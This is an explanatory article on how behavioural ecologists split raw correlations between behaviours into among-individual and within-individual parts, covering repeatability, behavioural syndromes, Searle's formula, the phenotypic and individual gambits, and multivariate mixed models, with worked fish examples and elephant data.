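# Separating among-individual from within-individual correlations in behaviour

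## Repeated behaviour, personality and the ambiguity of a raw correlation

A correlation between two behaviours can arise from differences among individuals, from variation within them, or from both. The among-individual correlation is between individuals' long-run average levels of the two behaviours, and the within-individual correlation is between their momentary departures from those averages. The raw (or phenotypic) correlation, computed directly from the measurements, mixes the two. Behavioural ecologists described this problem for research on animal personality around 2012, using methods from quantitative genetics, the study of how measurable traits such as size or growth are inherited. Researchers who work on language models now face the same problem when they ask whether a model's answers to many prompts reflect lasting dispositions.

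Suppose a biologist tests a hundred sticklebacks, small fish whose males defend territories, on a single afternoon. Each fish gets a boldness score for how soon it leaves cover after a simulated attack, and an aggression score for how often it attacks a rival. The bolder fish are also more aggressive. Some sticklebacks may always be bold and aggressive, while others are always timid and mild. Alternatively, the fish may differ only in how recently they have eaten, because hungry fish take more risks and fight harder, and different fish will be hungry next week. Either explanation would produce a positive correlation, so the biologist cannot tell which is right from that afternoon's scores alone.

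The hunger explanation is biologically plausible. Han and Dingemanse (2015), in *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality*, expect protein-deprived animals to be bolder and more aggressive than animals on a balanced diet, because they have less future reproduction to lose. How long the shortage lasts affects which correlation it contributes to. A missed meal changes behaviour for a day, so it contributes to the within-individual correlation. A poor diet during growth may shift an animal's average behaviour for life, creating a stable, non-genetic difference between animals that contributes to the among-individual correlation.

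### Variance, covariance and correlation

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads. It is the average squared distance from the mean. If four fish have boldness scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9, the mean is 6 and the distances from it are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 2.2.

Covariance extends the idea to two quantities. To calculate it, researchers multiply each fish's distance from the mean boldness by its distance from the mean aggression, then average the products over all the fish. Fish that are above average on both scores, or below average on both, raise the covariance, while fish that are above on one and below on the other lower it. Covariance depends on the units of measurement, so researchers usually divide it by the product of the two standard deviations to get the correlation,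 which runs from −1 to 1.

Behaviour is a labile trait, meaning that one individual can express it at different levels as circumstances change. The day of measurement therefore matters more for behaviour than for a trait such as adult body length. In *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*, Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä separate two kinds of variation: individuals differ in their average behaviour, and each individual also changes its behaviour from one occasion to the next. A single behavioural score reflects both kinds of variation.

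### Repeatability

Repeatability is the share of a behaviour's total variance that is due to stable differences between individuals:

repeatability = among-individual variance / (among-individual variance + within-individual variance)

*Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, by Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, traces repeatability to engineers who wanted to know how reliably a machine filled a bottle or produced a screw to fit a given nut. Differences between repeated measurements of the same screw are measurement error. Differences between repeated measurements of an animal also include real changes in its behaviour.

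Suppose 3, 5, 7 and 9 are now the four fish's long-run average boldness scores, and each fish scores 3 points above its own average on half of all days and 3 points below it on the other half. The variance of the averages is 5, as before, and the variance around each average is 3² = 9. The total variance is 14, so repeatability is 5/14, or about 0.36. Daily swings of this size can hide a large difference between fish, since the most timid fish on a bold day and the boldest fish on a timid day both score 6.

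In practice, researchers can only estimate the long-run averages, and a few tests give rough estimates. If four fish had no lasting differences but their scores varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, their averages over two tests would have an expected variance of about 9/2 = 4.5, close to the 5 in the example. Comparing the animals' averages is therefore not enough to estimate repeatability, which is one reason researchers turned to mixed models, regressions that estimate the variance contributed by groupings such as individuals.

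Repeatability is 0 when all individuals share the same average and 1 when each individual repeats itself exactly but differs from the others. It measures relative consistency, as Nakagawa and colleagues stress. If the daily swings shrink from 3 points to 1, repeatability in the example rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. If instead the four averages move closer together, repeatability falls, even though no fish has become more erratic. When Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues surveyed 430 researchers, 38% mistakenly thought that repeatability measures plasticity (how much individuals change their behaviour), either alone or together with individual differences.

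Typical repeatabilities are fairly close to that of the four fish. Nakagawa and colleagues give an average of around 0.37 for behaviour, a figure from a 2009 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of published results) by Bell and colleagues. It used 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species. Aggression, mating behaviour and habitat selection were the most repeatable kinds of behaviour, and activity, mate preference and migration were the least. Most of the studies had measured their animals only twice.

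An average repeatability of 0.37 leaves 63% of the variance within individuals. Dochtermann and Royauté (2019) note in *The mean matters* that most of the variation lies among individuals only when repeatability exceeds 0.5, which is higher than is typical for behaviour. Repeatability is also the correlation between two measurements of the same individual, as Wilson (2018) explains in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?* An animal that scores one standard deviation above the mean today should therefore score, on average, only 0.37 standard deviations above it next time. The correlation between a single score and the animal's own long-run average is the square root of 0.37, or about 0.61. If departures from that long-run average are independent between tests, averaging four tests raises the share of variance that reflects stable differences from 0.37 to about 0.70.

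That independence cannot be taken for granted. In the 2009 meta-analysis, animals tested twice within a year were more consistent than animals tested over longer gaps, at least after two unusually large studies were excluded. An animal tested twice in a short period is likely to be in a similar state both times. If a fish stays hungry for a fortnight and both tests fall within it, the effect of hunger on its behaviour will look like a lasting trait. Wilson makes the more general point that repeatability carries no information about the mechanism behind differences between individuals.

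The same ratio can be calculated for groupings other than individuals, such as social events, to show how strongly the occasion matters. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* reports that the repeatability of aggression was 0.14 by individual and 0.27 by social event. For retreating from another elephant, it was 0.01 by individual and 0.50 by social event. Whether a bull retreated depended a great deal on the event and hardly at all on which bull it was. A shared event could easily change several behaviours at once.

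### Animal personality and behavioural syndromes

"Animal personality" became the common label for repeatable differences in behaviour. In the survey by Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, the most popular of five definitions was consistent differences between individuals across time or contexts, but only 43.5% of respondents chose it. Statistically, the term means that a behaviour has among-individual variance, and therefore repeatability above zero.

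A behavioural syndrome involves at least two behaviours, or one behaviour in at least two situations. *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004), a review that did much to establish the term, defined a syndrome as "a suite of correlated behaviors reflecting between-individual consistency in behavior" across two or more situations. In this usage, a population has a syndrome, and each individual within it has a behavioural type, such as more or less aggressive. Consistency here means that individuals keep their rank. All the animals may become less aggressive when a predator appears, but the most aggressive one is still the most aggressive.

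Sih and colleagues were interested in syndromes because a stable link between behaviours could explain behaviour that otherwise looks like a mistake. In one species of fishing spider, some females apparently attack every male they meet and so never mate. One proposed explanation is that voracity helps young females, for whom food is scarce, but carries over into adulthood, where it ruins courtship. This explanation requires the same females to be voracious both when young and as adults. If all females were equally likely to attack when hungry, there would be no individual tendency to carry over. The review also describes the most familiar syndrome, which links aggression and boldness. More aggressive female funnel-web spiders came out of hiding sooner after a simulated attack.

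So the 2004 definition already specified a correlation among individuals, but later usage was often looser. Sih and colleagues had distinguished a context, meaning a functional category of behaviour such as feeding or mating, from a situation, meaning the conditions at one point in time. *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation* notes that other authors have not always kept to that distinction. Some also left out the reference to individuals. *Parasite manipulation of host personality*, for example, describes syndromes simply as correlations among behavioural traits and calls them "easily quantifiable", which they are if any correlation between behaviours counts as a syndrome.

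Many studies used whatever correlation they had. *Sex and the Syndrome*, a study of rock pool prawns, inferred a "complex behavioural syndrome" from rank correlations between behaviours, computed separately in each of two weeks. In the first week, more active prawns were also more exploratory (a correlation of 0.25) and less inclined to shoal (−0.4). Several behaviours correlated in both weeks, which is reassuring but does not rule out momentary states as the cause. Hunger, for example, could produce the same pattern each week even if different prawns were hungry. Correlating prawns' activity in one week with their shoaling in the other would be a better test, because a state that lasts only a few days could not link the two.

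The strongest correlations in the prawn study may also not all have been among individuals. Activity was consistent from week to week, but shoaling tendency was not. If prawns do not differ stably in how much they shoal, shoaling and activity cannot be correlated among individuals. A test can miss modest consistency, but the correlation of −0.4 between the two behaviours may still owe a lot to the state of each prawn during that week's tests.

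*Personality in the cockroach Diploptera punctata* tested for syndromes with rank correlations between thirteen pairs of measures. It excluded pairs of different traits recorded in the same assay because such measures are not independent. This keeps states that last no longer than one assay from affecting the correlations, but a state that persists from one assay to the next would still affect them.

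*Modular Fowl* (2007), a conference abstract, also gave an early warning. It reported that fowl's responses to one type of stimulus failed to predict their behaviour in other contexts, and concluded that external factors can produce what looks like a personality trait. Yet raw correlations have remained common. *The behaviour–performance continuum*, a review of studies linking behaviour to physical performance such as running speed, counted 56 significant correlations. Of these, 34 involved raw variation in at least one of the two traits, and only 18 were among-individual correlations. One likely cause, according to Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, is that researchers often do not collect or use repeated measurements, and so have to assume that raw variation is a good proxy for variation among individuals, an assumption now known as the "individual gambit".

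### Two scatterplots behind one

Two imaginary ponds show how badly the assumption can fail. Each holds four fish with average boldness scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each fish's daily score is 3 points above or below its average. Aggression has the same four averages and the same daily variation. The ponds differ only in how boldness and aggression are correlated.

One pond has stable types. Its fish rank in the same order for average boldness and average aggression, but their daily swings in the two behaviours are unrelated. The other pond has shared hunger. Its fish have average boldness scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9 and corresponding average aggression scores of 5, 9, 3 and 7, so the covariance between the averages is zero. Their daily swings, however, tend to coincide. On seven days out of nine, a fish is up on both behaviours or down on both, and on the other two days it is up on one and down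 on the other.

The biologist's raw scatterplot has one point for each fish on each day, and the covariance is 5 in both ponds. It comes entirely from the fish's averages in the pond with stable types, and entirely from the daily swings in the pond with shared hunger. There, the product of the two behaviours' swings is +9 on seven days and −9 on two, for a mean of 5. Each behaviour has a total variance of 14, so the raw correlation in both ponds is 5/14, or about 0.36.

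With enough repeated tests, the biologist could draw two further plots. The first has one point per fish, at its average boldness and average aggression. With stable types, the four points lie on a rising straight line, and with shared hunger they show no slope. For the second plot, the biologist subtracts each fish's averages from its daily scores and plots the differences. With stable types, these points fall equally often on the four corners of a square, so they show no slope. With shared hunger, most of them fall on the upper right and lower left corners.

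| Correlation | Stable types | Shared hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Individual averages (among-individual) | 1 | 0 |
| Departures from averages (within-individual) | 0 | 0.56 |

The two sources can also cancel each other out. If daily changes in boldness and aggression in the pond of stable types mostly went in opposite directions, with a covariance of −5, the raw correlation would be zero. A biologist with one test per fish would then conclude that the two traits were unrelated.

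Raw correlations in real data can be nearly as misleading. *Male mate choice in mosquitofish* reports all three correlations between shyness and activity for two groups of males. In the first group, the raw correlation was −0.45, the among-individual correlation −0.96 and the within-individual correlation −0.25. In the second, they were −0.24, −0.94 and 0.13. The raw correlation was about half as strong in the second group, but the among-individual estimates were almost the same. Those estimates were far from precise, however, and the interval around −0.96 ran from −0.99 to −0.36.

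## How a raw correlation splits into two parts, 1961 to 2012

Breeders faced the ambiguity of raw correlations decades before behavioural ecologists did. Suppose a farmer's best milkers are also the heaviest cows. Breeding from the best milkers will produce heavier calves if the same genes raise both milk yield and weight, but not if the two are correlated only because some cows grazed on better pasture. The farmer therefore needs to know how much of the correlation is genetic.

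In 1961 the statistician Shayle Searle published the algebra for splitting a raw correlation into two parts. In the standard model of quantitative genetics, an animal's measurement is the sum of a breeding value (the summed effects of its genes) and an environmental value (everything else). Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from differences in breeding values. Searle showed that the raw correlation between two traits is a weighted sum of the genetic correlation (between breeding values) and the environmental correlation (between environmental values). The weight on the genetic correlation is the square root of the product of the two heritabilities, and the weight on the environmental correlation is the square root of the product of the two shares of variance that remain after heritability.

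If both traits have a heritability of 0.8, the genetic correlation has a weight of 0.8 and the environmental correlation a weight of 0.2, so the raw correlation is usually close to the genetic one. Brommer and Kluen (2012) expect this for body measurements, which are highly heritable, in *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*. They put the heritability of personality traits at around 0.3 or lower. At 0.3, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and the raw correlation depends mostly on the environmental one.

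### The phenotypic gambit and Cheverud's conjecture

To estimate a genetic correlation, researchers need measurements of many animals whose family relationships they know. They lack such records for most wild species, so behavioural ecologists have instead relied on what the biologist Alan Grafen in 1984 called the "phenotypic gambit". An animal's phenotype is the traits an observer can measure, as opposed to its genes.

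The gambit was originally broader than a claim about correlations. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* describes it as the assumption that traits reflect their underlying genetics and that the genetic details hardly matter for the predictions being made. For example, to find out how many eggs a bird should lay, a biologist can count the surviving young from clutches of different sizes and assume that inheritance will not stop the best clutch size from spreading. This often works, but Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, showed that in evolutionary game theory the way genes produce traits can change evolution in ways that biologists cannot predict from the traits alone. If only animals with two different copies of a gene show the best behaviour, for instance, some of their offspring will have two identical copies, so the behaviour can never take over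 the whole population.

For correlations, the gambit means using the raw correlation in place of the genetic one. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* (2024) notes that this assumption has a more general name, Cheverud's conjecture, after the biologist James Cheverud, who argued for it in 1988.

Cheverud took 41 pairs of tables from the literature, each pair giving the genetic and raw correlations for one set of traits. Across all the studies, the squared genetic correlations were much higher on average than the squared raw ones, and the patterns were only broadly similar. In the studies with the largest samples, the squared genetic correlations were only slightly higher and the patterns were strikingly similar. Random error could explain this difference, because even when the true correlation is zero, an estimate that is too high or too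 low has a positive square, and errors tend to be larger in small samples. Cheverud concluded that much of the disagreement came from imprecise genetic estimates, and that raw correlations would often be fair substitutes for genetic ones.

Searle's formula shows how the conjecture could hold even for traits of low heritability. If two traits are equally heritable and their genetic and environmental correlations are both 0.4, the raw correlation is also 0.4, whatever the heritability. Cheverud's explanation was that genes and environment tend to affect growth and development in similar ways. For example, a better diet and genes for large size may both lengthen the arms and legs.

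There is less reason to expect raw and genetic correlations to agree where traits compete for the same resources. An animal that spends more energy on reproduction has less left for survival, which can produce a negative genetic correlation between the two. But an animal that finds more food can spend more on both, which produces a positive environmental correlation. Brommer and Kluen warn that such a trade-off could also exist between personality traits without showing in the raw correlation. According to *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations*, raw correlations have been good substitutes for genetic ones among body measurements and among behaviours, but rarely among life-history traits such as development time and lifespan. Even where the two agree in general, they can differ widely for a particular pair of traits.

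Evidence from behaviour has supported the conjecture better than the argument about trade-offs might suggest, although that evidence was limited in 2012. A 2011 review by Dochtermann, covering 13 species, found that genetic and raw correlations agreed in sign but not necessarily in size. Most of its data came from domestic or laboratory animals, so Brommer and Kluen tested the gambit on wild blue tits in Finland. Over three years they swapped nestlings between nests two days after hatching, so that some siblings grew up apart and some unrelated birds grew up together. The study covered 2,896 nestlings from 271 families. On day 16 the researchers held each nestling on its back and counted its struggles, timed its breathing, and scored how long it resisted while they measured its body.

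The three behaviours had heritabilities between 0.16 and 0.29. For one pair of them, the genetic correlation was −0.75, the residual correlation (between the parts of the two behaviours that neither genes nor nests explained) was −0.38, and the raw correlation was −0.46. The raw correlation therefore had the same sign as the genetic correlation but was much weaker. With heritabilities in that range, the genetic correlation can have contributed at most about −0.22 to the raw correlation. Non-genetic sources supplied the rest, and they happened to act in the same direction. If they had been equally strong in the opposite direction, the raw correlation would have been positive.

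Newer evidence is similarly mixed. *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* (2026) reports a genetic correlation between boldness and survival that was higher than the raw one. It cautions that the two correlations may agree more readily in a laboratory, where conditions vary less. In Searle's formula, lower environmental variance raises heritability, which gives the genetic correlation more weight.

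### From genes to individuals

Brommer and Kluen could separate genes from other influences by comparing relatives. But they tested each nestling on only one day, so they could not separate its lasting non-genetic character from its state that day. To do that, researchers have to test the same individuals again. Researchers disputed the need for this in 2012, in an exchange about a proposed measure called "syndrome deviation".

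In *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviours with implications for behavioural syndromes* (2012), Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg noted that researchers usually demonstrated behavioural syndromes with raw correlations. Herczeg and Garamszegi wanted to study how syndromes evolve, but a correlation describes a population, while natural selection acts on individuals. They therefore proposed measuring each individual's syndrome deviation, which is how far it departs from a hypothetical perfect syndrome where each animal has the same rank for both behaviours. A fish that ranks third for both boldness and aggression has a deviation of zero, while a fish that ranks first for boldness and last for aggression has a large deviation.

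In *Defining behavioural syndromes and the role of 'syndrome deviation' in understanding their evolution*, Dingemanse, Dochtermann and Nakagawa (2012) replied that a raw correlation reflects both among-individual and within-individual correlations, and that only a non-zero among-individual correlation is a syndrome. This matters for syndrome deviation because a fish may depart from the others' pattern for only a day. In the pond with stable types, all four fish have the same long-run rank for boldness and aggression, so their true deviations are zero. Suppose that on the day of the test, the fish with long-run averages of 7 scores 3 points lower on boldness and 3 higher on aggression, giving it scores of 4 and 10. The other three score 6, 8 and 12 for boldness and 0, 8 and 6 for aggression, which their daily swings allow. The first fish is then the least bold and the most aggressive of the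 four, so its measured syndrome deviation is as large as it can be, even though all of it is temporary.

The definition agreed with that of Sih and colleagues, and the commentary also linked it explicitly to one term of a formula. That formula has the same form as Searle's, with repeatability in place of heritability and the among-individual correlation in place of the genetic correlation. The individual gambit likewise takes the place of the phenotypic gambit.

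The among-individual correlation is still not a genetic correlation. Han and Dingemanse divide its causes into genetic and environmental ones. The same genes may affect both behaviours, or animals may tend to inherit particular versions of different genes together. The environmental causes are lasting, such as a poor diet during growth. Repeatability includes these environmental effects, so it is normally at least as high as heritability.

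### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from a simple model of a single score:

measurement = population mean + individual value + departure

The individual value is the animal's long-run average minus the population mean. The departure is this score minus the animal's long-run average. In the ponds, the population mean for boldness is 6. A fish with a long-run average of 9 has an individual value of 3, and if it scores 6 today, its departure is −3.

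Covariance is an average product of distances from the mean. Each distance is now an individual value plus a departure, so multiplying a fish's distances for boldness and aggression gives four products. Averaged over all fish and days, these become four covariances:

- between the individual values for boldness and aggression (the among-individual covariance)
- between the departures for boldness and aggression (the within-individual covariance)
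- between individual values for boldness and departures for aggression
- between departures for boldness and individual values for aggression

If both covariances between individual values and departures are zero, this leaves:

raw covariance = among-individual covariance + within-individual covariance

To turn this into correlations, divide everything by the product of the two behaviours' total standard deviations. The among-individual covariance is the among-individual correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the individual values. Repeatability, R, is the variance of the individual values divided by the total variance, so the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the total standard deviation is √R. For the departures, the corresponding ratio is √(1 − R). With R₁ and R₂ as the repeatabilities of the two behaviours, the result is:

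r_raw = r_among × √(R₁R₂) + r_within × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

In the two ponds, both repeatabilities are 5/14, or about 0.36, so the weights are 0.36 and 0.64. With stable types, the raw correlation is 1 × 0.36 + 0 × 0.64 = 0.36. With shared hunger, it is 0 × 0.36 + 0.56 × 0.64, which is also 0.36.

One of the formula's two assumptions is that the levels are additive, so that a departure adds to or subtracts from the individual's value. This assumption would fail if, for example, a hungry day made bold fish much more aggressive and timid fish only slightly more so. The effect of hunger would then depend on the individual, and both the repeatability and the correlations could change with the test conditions.

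The other assumption, that individual values do not covary with departures, can be violated by careless sampling. Suppose that all four fish have the same average aggression of 6, but the two boldest enter the trap first and the biologist tests them before they have eaten. Hunger raises their aggression to 9, while the two timid fish, tested after a meal, score 3. With individual values for boldness of −3, −1, 1 and 3, the covariance between boldness and aggression is (9 + 3 + 3 + 9)/4 = 6. This covariance comes entirely from the order of testing, because the fish do not differ in average aggression, and it would exist even if their boldness never changed from day to day. Repeating the tests in the same order would make the error worse, because the effect of the order would look like a lasting difference in aggression. Testing the fish in random order prevents this.

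Psychologists use the same formula for people. In the supporting material for *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, Hamaker cautions that the within-individual correlation pools everyone's departures and need not equal the correlation for a typical person. In one of Hamaker's examples, two measures have a covariance of 1 in every person. Both measures have a variance of 1.25 in half of the people and 5 in the other half, so each person's correlation is 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The average person's correlation is 0.5. The pooled within-individual correlation, which is the average covariance divided by the average variance, is 1/3.125, or 0.32. It is lower because people whose scores vary more have more influence on it.

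### How much each part counts

The within-individual correlation has the larger weight whenever the two repeatabilities add up to less than 1, as they do when both are below 0.5. Its weight is the square root of (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂), while the weight of the among-individual correlation is the square root of R₁R₂. The first product equals 1 − R₁ − R₂ + R₁R₂, which is larger than R₁R₂ if R₁ + R₂ is less than 1. The average repeatability of behaviour is about 0.37, so for most pairs of behaviours the among-individual correlation, which defines a syndrome, has the smaller weight in the raw correlation.

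For the African elephants described earlier, individual repeatability was 0.14 for aggression and 0.01 for retreating, so the weight on the among-individual correlation is √(0.14 × 0.01), or only about 0.04, compared with 0.92 for the within-individual correlation. Even if the most aggressive bulls were always the least inclined to retreat, this would lower the raw correlation by only about 0.04.

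If the two repeatabilities are equal, the weights add up to 1 and the raw correlation lies between the among-individual and within-individual correlations. Otherwise the weights add up to less than 1, and the raw correlation can be closer to zero than either. Another of Hamaker's examples has repeatabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, an among-individual correlation of 0.5 and a within-individual correlation of 0.32. Both weights are √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the raw correlation is 0.25, lower than both. Pairing a very stable trait with a very changeable one weakens the raw correlation even when the among-individual and within-individual correlations are similar.

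The formula also helps to explain the mosquitofish results. If shyness and activity were equally repeatable, the three reported correlations would imply a repeatability of about 0.28 in the first group of males and 0.35 in the second. The among-individual part would then contribute about −0.27 to the raw correlation in the first group and −0.33 in the second, and the within-individual part about −0.18 and +0.09. On these rough figures, the raw correlation was weaker in the second group because of how the males' behaviour changed between tests, even though the lasting link between shyness and activity contributed slightly more there.

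### Dilution, cancellation and reversal

With a repeatability of 0.37 for both behaviours, the among-individual correlation has a weight of 0.37 and the within-individual correlation a weight of 0.63. Suppose boldness and aggression have an among-individual correlation of 0.5 and a within-individual correlation of zero. The raw correlation is then 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.19, so a fairly strong syndrome appears as a weak correlation because the daily changes in the two behaviours are unrelated. A biologist who tests fifty fish once each has about a 25% chance of finding a correlation of 0.19 statistically significant at the 5% level. If the biologist could observe each fish's long-run averages directly, the chance of detecting the correlation of 0.5 would be about 96%.

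The two parts can also cancel out. Suppose that, in a variant of the pond with stable types, bolder fish are more aggressive in the long run (an among-individual correlation of 0.6), but a fish that has just fought is tired and hides for longer (a within-individual correlation of −0.4). The raw correlation is then 0.6 × 0.37 − 0.4 × 0.63, or about −0.03.

The most misleading case is a reversal, in which the raw and among-individual correlations have opposite signs. Suppose bolder fish are on average less aggressive (an among-individual correlation of −0.5), but hunger makes any fish both bolder and more aggressive (a within-individual correlation of 0.6). The raw correlation is −0.5 × 0.37 + 0.6 × 0.63, or about +0.19, the same as in the case of dilution. A biologist who finds a raw correlation of 0.19 cannot tell from it whether the among-individual correlation is 0.5 or −0.5.

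Patterns like these could make the findings of different studies look inconsistent. Tuni and colleagues (2018) used a version of the formula to explain why studies of traits expressed before and after mating had found positive, negative and no raw correlations. Two studies can disagree because the lasting correlations differ between species or because the measurement conditions differ. Reversals may still be uncommon. *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes* warns that correlations at different levels need not agree, but concludes that raw correlations capture the among-individual ones.

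Dilution can be corrected with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, long before research on animal personality, to adjust correlations for unreliable measurements. For single tests, the method divides the raw correlation by √(R₁R₂). In the case of dilution, 0.185/0.37 recovers the true value of 0.5. *Estimating Phenotypic Correlations* recommends an estimator based on Spearman's equation for traits that vary within individuals. In its simulations, testing many individuals a few times each was usually the best use of a fixed number of tests, although traits with low repeatability could require more tests of fewer individuals. It advises against using the corrected value to test whether a correlation differs from zero, because this produces too many false positives.

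Spearman's correction uses the variances of each trait but not the covariance between their departures from each individual's average, so it works only if the within-individual correlation is zero. In the pond with shared hunger, the correction gives 0.36/0.36 = 1, which indicates a perfect syndrome although none exists. In the reversal case, it gives about +0.52 when the true value is −0.5. Here the correction makes the estimate worse because it enlarges the whole raw correlation as if it all came from lasting differences between fish.

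### Why averaging a few tests is not enough

A natural response is to test each fish several times, average its scores and correlate the averages. The departures partly cancel out in an average, so this does reduce the problem. But they do not cancel out completely, and what remains of them still covaries. If each fish takes n tests and its departures are independent from one test to the next, then:

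covariance of individual means = among-individual covariance + within-individual covariance / n

In the reversal case, with the total variance of each behaviour set to 1, the among-individual covariance is −0.5 × 0.37 = −0.185 and the within-individual covariance is 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.378. With three tests per fish, the covariance of the means is −0.185 + 0.378/3 = −0.059. The variance of the means follows the same rule, so it is 0.37 + 0.63/3 = 0.58. The correlation between the means is therefore −0.059/0.58, or about −0.10, which has the right sign but is far from the among-individual correlation of −0.5.

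| Case | Among-individual | Within-individual | Single test | Mean of 3 tests | Mean of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Cancellation | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Reversal | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.19 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

With two tests per fish, the number used in most studies in the 2009 meta-analysis of repeatability, the correlation in the case of reversal would be about 0.01, so the biologist would find no sign of the syndrome despite repeating every test. To bring the correlation to −0.45, each fish would need 36 tests, and by then it might well have grown used to the simulated attack. Testing more fish does not help. With a million fish tested three times each, the correlation between the means would still be −0.10, and its narrow margin of error would make the wrong answer look more certain.

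Averaging helps even less if the tests are so close together that a fish is in the same state each time, because its departures from its usual behaviour then hardly cancel out.

The same problem arises in psychology, where researchers may question people many times over days or weeks. Haslbeck and Epskamp (2024) demonstrated it with simulations and a derivation in *Observed correlations between person-means depend on within-person correlations*. They point out that it affects both correlations calculated directly from people's averages and some stepwise methods for fitting more complex models, including one in the popular software package mlVAR.

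Researchers can find the among-individual correlation from repeated tests if they do more than average them. One way, as with the prawns, is to compare boldness on one day with aggression on another. If departures are independent between days, the covariance between these scores equals the among-individual covariance. In the reversal case it is −0.185, and Spearman's correction is now legitimate, since −0.185/0.37 gives −0.5.

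Another way is to keep the averages and subtract the remaining effect of the departures. The biologist can estimate the within-individual covariance from how each fish's scores vary around its own average, allowing for the small number of tests. A third of that covariance is 0.126, and subtracting it from the covariance of the means, −0.059, leaves −0.185. A third of the within-individual variance is 0.21, and subtracting it from the variance of the means, 0.58, leaves 0.37. The ratio is again −0.5. Multivariate mixed models can estimate these variances and covariances together, even when some animals have taken more tests than others.

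## Estimating both correlations with a multivariate mixed model, 2009 to 2017

Quantitative geneticists had used multivariate mixed models for decades before Dingemanse and Dochtermann (2013) presented them to behavioural ecologists in *Quantifying individual variation in behaviour*. Their paper explains how the models divide variation in a behaviour, and correlations between behaviours, into among-individual and within-individual parts. The terms "animal personality" and "behavioural syndrome" had lacked formal statistical definitions, which the models provide in terms of among-individual variance and covariance.

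### Two equations and two matrices

A mixed model for one behaviour has the same parts as the earlier equation for a single score: a population mean, an individual value and a departure, which statisticians call a residual. The model does not take each fish's average as exact. It assumes that the individual values come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the biologist estimates the variance of that distribution. A second variance describes the residuals. With two behaviours, there are two equations:

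boldness = mean boldness + fixed effects + individual value for boldness + residual for boldness

aggression = mean aggression + fixed effects + individual value for aggression + residual for aggression

Fixed effects are influences that the model assumes to be the same for every fish, such as a general drop in boldness after the first test. Each fish has one pair of individual values, which stays the same in every test, and a new pair of residuals in each test. The two members of a pair can covary, so the model has one 2×2 covariance matrix for the individual values and another for the residuals. Suppose the biologist obtains these estimates:

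| | Individuals: boldness | Individuals: aggression | Residuals: boldness | Residuals: aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 4 | −3 | 9 | 6 |
| Aggression | −3 | 9 | 6 | 16 |

In the matrix for individuals, 4 and 9 are the variances of the fish's long-run average boldness and aggression. The covariance of −3 means that fish that are bolder on average tend to be less aggressive on average. It appears twice because the order of the two traits doesn't affect their covariance. In the residual matrix, 9 and 16 are the variances of boldness and aggression around each fish's own averages. The covariance of 6 means that a fish tends to be more aggressive than usual on days when it is bolder than usual.

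Each correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The among-individual correlation is −3/√(4 × 9) = −0.5, and the within-individual correlation is 6/√(9 × 16) = 0.5. To get the raw correlation, the biologist adds the two matrices, which gives variances of 13 and 25 and a covariance of 3. The result is 3/√(13 × 25), or about 0.17. The repeatabilities are 4/13, or about 0.31, for boldness and 9/25, or 0.36, for aggression.

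Comparing scores from the same day with scores from different days separates the two covariances. Boldness on one day and aggression on another have a covariance of −3, which is the among-individual covariance. Scores from the same day have a covariance of 3, and the difference, 6, is the residual covariance. Software handles uneven data by searching for the variances, covariances and fixed effects that would make the observed scores most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Biologists usually use a restricted version (REML), which accounts for the fixed effects also being estimates and so avoids underestimating the variances.

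In *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation*, a tutorial on tracking data, Hertel and Niemelä (2020) fitted a model with three behaviours to 3,759 weekly records from 35 African elephants in Namibia. Each record held the mean distance walked per day, the mean residence time (how long the elephant stayed within a small circle) and the turn-angle correlation, which is high when an elephant's movements centre on one area and low when it explores more. The table shows their estimates with 95% intervals. The last column comes from adding the two matrices.

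| Pair of behaviours | Among-individual | Within-individual | Implied raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and residence time | −0.42 (−0.68 to −0.08) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | −0.06 |
| Distance and turn-angle correlation | −0.03 (−0.37 to 0.30) | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.29) | 0.18 |
| Turn-angle correlation and residence time | 0.22 (−0.11 to 0.53) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.09) | −0.04 |

The strongest raw correlation is between distance and turn-angle correlation, but it comes almost entirely from week-to-week changes within individuals. Distance and residence time have the clearest correlation among individuals, even though their raw correlation is near zero. A biologist using only the raw correlations would therefore have picked the wrong pair as a syndrome. The among-individual correlations also have much wider intervals than the within-individual ones, because they depend on only 35 elephants rather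 than thousands of weeks. Tracking the same elephants for longer would hardly narrow the among-individual intervals.

### Which measurements the model needs

Estimating both matrices requires repeated measurements of both behaviours on the same individuals, though the number of tests can vary among animals. Data from an animal tested only once still help estimate the population mean and the total variance, but not how that variance is divided between the two levels.

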